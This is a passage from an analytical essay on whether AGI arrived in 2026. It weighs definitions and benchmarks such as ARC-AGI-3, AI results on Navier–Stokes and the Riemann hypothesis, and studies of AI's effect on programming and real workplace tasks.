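- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
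- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The four think that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any human reaches it. They answer most objections by comparing models with people. When critics object that models invent facts, they reply that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being almost unable to move.

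This rebuts the demand for perfection, but it works less well when AI lacks abilities that nearly every adult has. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd accepts that AI is superhuman at some mental tasks but denies that it is AGI, because it is still worse than almost everyone at others. A manager whose new employee forgot everything overnight would not see that as normal human imperfection. None of the three tiers, as Johnson describes them, tests for this kind of failure.

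The same score can also mean different things for a person and a model. An Olympiad contestant has practised on perhaps a few thousand problems, while a model may have trained on millions, so the model's success is weaker evidence that it could cope with something new. To address this, researchers have to test models on tasks that nobody has seen before.

### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He thought people might later date AGI's creation to about that time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus made the same complaint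 about Huang, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reports that Brockman put himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Astra does not clearly meet that standard. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That is well short of "almost any", though people also fail some tasks on such tests.

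Huang had already said that AGI existed, under a definition that an AI agent could meet by building a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By his definition, AGI existed before Astra.

Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it works autonomously and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. On this definition, a change in the labour market could change whether the same model counts as AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

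### Levels instead of a line

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that rates performance separately from generality, so a narrow program can still rate highly on performance. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system beats everyone. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the scale puts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, at Virtuoso among narrow systems, and the chatbots of about 2024 at Emerging AGI.

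Results depend on how many tasks have to meet the standard. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on seven tasks out of ten and the 10th on the other three. It is a Virtuoso if only most tasks have to meet the standard, but not even Competent if all of them do. Its average, about the 72nd percentile, would put it in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the levels as minimum thresholds across tasks, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* says that a Competent system needs to reach the 50th percentile only on most of them. Current models' abilities are uneven enough that this difference could change a system's rating by several levels.

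Other critics object to classifying every system as either narrow or general, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality in 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that Google DeepMind's scale has no single threshold for AGI and no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks. DeepMind reports in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, nobody can say which percentile a model has reached. The scale helps make claims precise, but so far nobody has used it to rate the newest models convincingly.

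### Scoring ten human abilities

A more exact proposal comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of results on human mental tests and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. They take ten broad abilities from it and give each one ten points:

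| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. The tests of storing memories, for example, include recalling yesterday's grocery list or the name of someone introduced the day before, and neither model earned any points on them.

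The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, but the improvement was uneven. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and could gain nothing more there, while the score for memory storage had not changed. A straight line through the two results, which would reach 100 in early 2029, is therefore a poor guide to future scores. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models.

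Products built on GPT-5 can seem more capable than its score suggests, because they work around its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A program can feed an entire body of code into the model's working memory with each request, so the model never has to learn it. A search tool can supply facts that the model would otherwise make up. The researchers think the first method takes too much computation for work that lasts weeks, and the second can't replace a memory of the model's own experience.

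The equal weights are hard to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever it scores on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that even a model with a total score of 90 would be badly impaired without long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

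*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises simple averaging, which lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. The geometric mean is much stricter. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

GPT-5 scores 57% on the ordinary average and 0% on the geometric mean. If its successor earned one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero and was otherwise identical, the ordinary average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to 49%. Most of that second increase would come from the formula, as with all-or-nothing scoring in the research on emergent abilities.

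### Astra against the published tests

The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's main research conference, looked for tests that Astra might have passed and concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, although researchers have proposed many. The Coffee Test, associated with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. AI researcher Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay.

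Astra's results on current benchmarks vary a lot. It nearly saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, but OpenAI reports only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some older proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Nobody has directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

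The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence for the AGI claims comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, designed the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

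Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, and has to experiment to learn the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. A first level might teach one simple mechanism, and later levels combine several. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist and can block one another. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately different, so that practising on the public games helps less.

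ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games to see whether people could play them. Ten people tried each game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game qualified if at least two people finished every level on their first encounter with it. The often-quoted statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that an average person can finish all of them.

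The score for each completed level compares the number of actions that the AI needed with a human baseline, which is close to the median among people who finished the level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An AI that beats the baseline gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes one fifteenth of the result.

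At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. A system would also score 0.50% if it finished only the first level of every game and took about 3.7 times as many actions as a human.

By September the record was far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on 55 private games with the foundation's Standard harness, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" built on OpenAI's features. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that AI would keep needing more trial and error than people even once it could finish the games.

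The squared score exaggerates differences in efficiency. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person, so most of the rise comes from games that earlier models could not figure out.

### One model with two scores

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Astra can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to select what goes in them. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, replacing old material with a condensed version.

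| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Keeping track of the game seems to have mattered more than reasoning for longer.

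OpenAI had already complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Changing both settings raised the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on them. If that is right, Astra may be better than an average person at these games even with the Standard harness, although the private games are harder for people too.

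Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the private games with the official harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own reports did this. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for a single new model.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one around a few public games. In earlier tests, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's human designers had supplied much of the intelligence. OpenAI's adapter is different because its features were not designed for these games, any developer can use them, and they worked across 55 games that Astra had not seen.

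It therefore seems fair to call Astra with its adapter general at learning games of this type. The case for the model alone is weaker, because it lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes. Some people will find that harsh, since a person who lost their train of thought after every move would struggle too. But anyone who counts the memory features as part of the system should attribute the generality to the whole system, and should test it on other tasks too. ARC Prize is stricter and thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

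The games also cover only a small part of what people do. Unlike most real problems, they have fixed rules and definite endings. A company could raise its score by training a model on many similar games, which might not help with anything else. Keeping the test games private does not rule this out. Astra's best run was also expensive, at about $340 a game, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for solving it. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability but says it is not claiming the model is AGI.

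### The sceptics' arguments after Astra

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data. In the October 2025 lecture that R&D World describes, he gave examples of models that mislabel the parts of an elephant, draw five hands when asked for three, and produce wiring diagrams that could kill someone. He also said the benefits of scaling were fading. ARC-AGI-3 considerably weakens his argument about unfamiliar problems, because the private games were new and the best models of March could hardly play them. The faster growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024 weakens his claim about scaling, at least if scaling includes reinforcement learning.

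His point about reliability has held up better. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses factual questions to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The Next Web reports that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for Astra. That is a large improvement, but the rate would still be unacceptable in a person whose job is to answer factual questions.

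Marcus has also changed his standard. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he now uses ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage chose, and treats success at eight of them as strong evidence. Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because hardly any well-educated adult could do Nobel-calibre science, but Astra has not met the easier standard in *A Definition of AGI* either.

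Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes a deeper objection. He argues that predicting text cannot teach a system how the physical world behaves. An intelligent system, in his view, needs a world model, an internal simulation that it can use to predict the effects of its actions before it acts. Text contains surprisingly little of the necessary information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second:

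16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

This is about as much data as the largest language models get from text that would take a person many thousands of years to read. Most academics seem to share at least LeCun's conclusion. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025).

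Astra's play in the games is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. It kept notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next, in a compact shorthand it had devised. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote simulations of the games and checked their predictions against what happened. These are world models in the ordinary sense. But they describe small grids with exact rules, whereas LeCun is mainly concerned with a continuous, unpredictable world, where robots' slow progress with laundry still supports his view.

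Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper on emergence with the Krakauers, has long questioned what such tests measure. An exam that measures an ability in people may not measure it in a machine that reaches the answers differently. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles about patterns in strings of letters, then repeated them with the alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which suggests that they had partly relied on familiar sequences. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this concern, since its games are new and guessing lowers the score. It doesn't show that a system that is good at the games has other abilities too, as a person might. Rebecca Johnson makes the same point about Astra. A high score shows that a system does well on the benchmark, but she thinks more evidence is needed to show that it belongs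 to a new category of intelligence.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure that Astra fails at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but people also fail at things that are trivial for a machine, and one silly mistake is weak evidence about general intelligence. His better argument is that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that a single test may never cover everything "general" implies.

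Nick Bostrom's objection is about learning. He compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", The Week reports. According to The Decoder, a 2025 expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also listed the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a human-like memory for events among the main weaknesses of current designs.

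The evidence has weakened Bostrom's argument less than the others. Astra clearly learns within a game, and the adapter shows how much a better short-term record can help. But Astra's weights stay the same, so nothing it works out in one game becomes part of the model. Software can save notes for later, and good enough notes might eventually make the objection unimportant in practice. Researchers could test this by giving a system months of related work and measuring whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

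In the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 received seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to what the ARC-AGI-3 games require. Even if Astra's performance on those games merited all ten, the extra three points would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

### Does AGI have a boundary?

Perhaps there is no line to cross. Musser writes that anyone who draws a precise one has simply decided how much is enough, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The Week quotes the Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who say that humans and machines are not advancing along a single scale. Reynolds treats general intelligence as a cluster of properties instead of a checklist, which is how biologists often think of species. Members of a species share most of a set of features, and no single feature has an exact cut-off.

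Many useful words are vague in this way. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, though one is clearly too few and a lorryload is clearly enough. Some philosophers therefore call a statement definitely true only if it is true under every reasonable definition of the vague word. By that standard, a chess computer is definitely not AGI. A system that did everything a well-educated adult can do, including learning a new job over several months, would count under nearly every definition. "Astra is AGI" is true under some reasonable definitions and false under others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

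If this is right, there is no exact date of arrival. But a claim still needs a definition, even when the boundary is vague. Brockman and Huang could have said which standard they had in mind, so that other people could check it. Progress can also be sudden when the boundary is blurred, because a model could be so much better than the one before that it passes through the whole disputed region. Astra made a leap of that size on ARC-AGI-3, but no comparable leap is known for long-term memory or reliability.

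### What researchers said in October 2026

In the Cybernews poll, which ran from 1 to 9 October, about a month after Astra's release, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists. The poll's definition of AGI, which also covers tasks unlike those the system was trained on, is fairly close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Playtech reports that another 19.4% expected AGI in three to five years, and only 3.9% thought it impossible. A smaller share, 5.9%, said that superintelligence, meaning ability well above that of the best human experts, already exists.

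Only 103 people took part, so 22.3% is 23 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. People who answer an online poll about AGI may also differ from those who ignore it. All the respondents had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed, but their fields ranged from safety to robotics. Nearly 44% were from Europe and only 21% from North America, where many of the leading companies are.

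Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. More people said that AGI exists (22.3%) than said that current methods are enough to reach it (19.4%, or 20 people), so at least three people must have said that AGI exists without agreeing that current methods are enough to build it. More people also said that AI can already improve itself recursively with little human help (26.2%) than said that AGI exists.

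## Does work outside the tests show a jump?

Mathematics offers the strongest case for a jump in real work. Unlike benchmark questions, open mathematical problems have no known answers, but a computer can often check a solution once someone finds it.

### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

High-school mathematics was still hard for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep. The mathematician Tim Gowers pointed out that the model had relied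 on difficult work by people, though he thought no person should get credit for the solution itself.

One success is little evidence of how often a model fails, and companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried or what they spent. Epoch AI addressed this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were all unsolved in August 2026. Every model gets the same harness, a default budget of $300 per problem and no human help. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main website on Erdős problems, chose the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

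The models have to submit proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes undetected errors very unlikely, but a model with the right idea scores nothing if it can't formalise it. The problems have no complete published solutions to copy, though a model may still assemble one from known results. The benchmark's paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, accepts that combining results this way can be legitimate research and that its originality is hard to judge. Because the test conditions are fixed, comparing successive models on the set could reveal a jump, at least until solutions appear in their training text.

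OpenAI spent far more than $300 on its best-known result. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems, is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can. The Next Web reports that roughly 10,000 agents reached the result in about 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for 100 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars". According to OpenAI, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems they attempted.

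Lean accepted the proof. Mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents, Quanta Magazine reports, and the proof built on earlier work by other people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to attack such equations using an outside force acting on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then pursued this approach with Claude for about a year, according to Scientific American. In August they settled the simpler case of fluids without friction. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work. OpenAI's proof also needs an outside force, which the official problem allows. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result.

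On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company lists itself as the only author, so readers can't tell how much any person contributed.

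Human experts have worked through at least one of OpenAI's recent proofs. It concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous problem in mathematics. One mathematician called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It is unclear how mathematicians as a whole have reacted. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol has been collecting their views, but he writes in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) that he wants a structured discussion, not statistics.

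### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can estimate how many there are below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is only about 130 too high. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors with the zeros of the zeta function, the points where its value is zero. He proposed that every zero, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

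On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved this, along with a generalised version for a family of related functions. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Many people repeated that figure, but he later said it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

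A proof in Lean could mislead people if the code stated a different problem, relied on an unproved assumption or exploited a bug in the checker. All three now look very unlikely. Experts had already stated the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The day after his announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two of the programs that accepted the proof have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false one.

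Other mathematicians checked the proof themselves. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of Sutherland's checks took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer, and he published the files so that others could repeat it (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed.

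The proof is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in ordinary mathematical language, but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Clay Institute will recognise a solution only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

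Alpöge gave Claude substantial mathematical help as well as the problem. He started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a related but easier problem, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. In the account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced Stepanov's technique. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X steps, or a thousand steps when X is one million.

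After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense. Specialists who read it told Quanta Magazine much the same. Still, in the magazine's view, this result, unlike other recent ones, required the expertise of its human guide. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

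Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that name, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that AI has separated having a proof from understanding it. He does not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. If the result required an exceptional mathematician, it reflects a smaller change in AI than if anyone with the same model could repeat it.

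### How large was the jump in mathematics?

Claude had made a less noticed advance in August. Anthropic had asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that did not work, and the staff did little more than encourage it.

This record has enough history for the formula that AI Impacts used to measure jumps in technology. The proven share rose from a third in 1974 to 41.6% in 2020, or about 0.18 percentage points a year:

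25.6 / 0.18 − 6 ≈ 136 years

By AI Impacts' standard that is a large jump, and a later starting year would make it larger, because the record had almost stopped improving. However, a jump in what mathematicians know doesn't necessarily mean a jump in AI. If AI improves smoothly until it can find an idea that people have missed for decades, the record jumps that year, even though the model may be only slightly better than its predecessor.

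James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in August that there was "no pathway" from the approaches then available to the hypothesis itself. He may still be right about those approaches, since the November proof derives from Stepanov's argument. But other experts misjudged the date. Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, so the proof was a surprise of 3.3 bits. The Metaculus forecast was still around 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz points out that many people there don't keep their predictions up to date.

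Solving an open problem is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because an argument with one gap proves nothing. A sudden success can therefore come without a sudden gain in ability. It is harder to explain the whole sequence this way, because within six months AI went from its first historically significant solution to solving the most famous problem in mathematics, with hundreds of lesser problems solved in between. The companies also switched to newer models and much larger budgets during those months. Without a record of earlier attempts under fixed conditions, nobody can say how much the newer models and the larger budgets each contributed.

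Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the proof an especially bad sign because people had said in advance that solving this problem would be a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to work for anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI. Most jobs have no equivalent of Lean, so his prediction doesn't cover them. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

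### Programming since December 2025

Programming is partly checkable, since tests can show that code runs but not that it is well designed or worth having. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents were "cognitively lacking" and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. By his own account, he did about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those proportions in December.

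Karpathy called coding agents the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". But he also complained that agents made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote far more code than a job required.

If many programmers went through the same change, agents crossed a practical threshold for them in about a month. This could have happened without a sudden improvement in the models. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had about the same 80% time horizon as older models. Some of the change may have come from better harnesses, or from programmers trying agents again after earlier disappointments.

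Programmers' impressions are unreliable evidence of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed for about half. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a larger trial that August. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time. Both results are consistent with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance biased the measurement, but it is also evidence that they found the tools worth using.

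Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output on a larger scale and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At those rates, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

Part of the explanation is that someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and deploy it. If coding had previously taken up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30%. Some of the extra code may also be wasteful, as Karpathy complained, or may go into programs that are never released. Programmers can therefore experience a dramatic change that makes only a modest difference to users. The study is much better evidence of a practical threshold in writing code than in producing software that people want.

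### Real tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their employees' tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Naam's equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

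Naam compares these with the horizons expected from the models' benchmark scores, using the rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long as its real tasks, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

Exponential growth could close this 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and forecasts based on benchmarks will be wrong about the pace of progress on real tasks as well as its level.

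METR had expected a considerable gap, because the times it uses come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If that difference explained a factor of ten, a factor of three or four would remain unexplained.

Requests that fail for reasons unrelated to length could account for much of the rest, because the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to them. Suppose that 15% of requests fail because of missing information or a broken tool, however short they are. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the AI then has to succeed at about 94% of the others. On the gentle curve that METR's estimates imply for Claude Opus 4.5, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 11. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures from OpenAI's figure, so the adjusted figure depends heavily on whether he removed enough of them. Google's nine-minute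 figure has no such adjustment.

The choice of an 80% success rate also greatly affects the measured horizon. If the same gentle curve applied at OpenAI, a 16-minute horizon at 80% would correspond to nearly three hours at 50%. OpenAI's data include successes on much longer work, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

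Slow growth in the real-task horizon could also result from how employees choose tasks. They may hand over more difficult work as models improve, so the success rate can stay level while the AI does more. To separate this effect from changes in the models' ability, a company would have to give its new and old models the same sample of real requests.

The benchmark side of the comparison has problems too. It uses a rule fitted to older models, and METR does not trust its own measurements for the longest tasks. Still, Naam is right that a nine-hour horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean people can hand over a day's work and expect a finished result. The evidence is weaker for his claim that real ability is growing slowly.

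In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two much larger jobs. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, since agents that succeed half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The result does fit the difference between research and fields like programming and mathematics, because no compiler or proof checker can decide whether a piece of research answers its question convincingly.

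### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people expect abrupt change because they confuse what AI can do with the effects it has. Researchers invent methods, companies build products on them, and then people and organisations have to adopt the products. Each stage has its own pace. A company may need to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can use a tool that already works.

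Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. Large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

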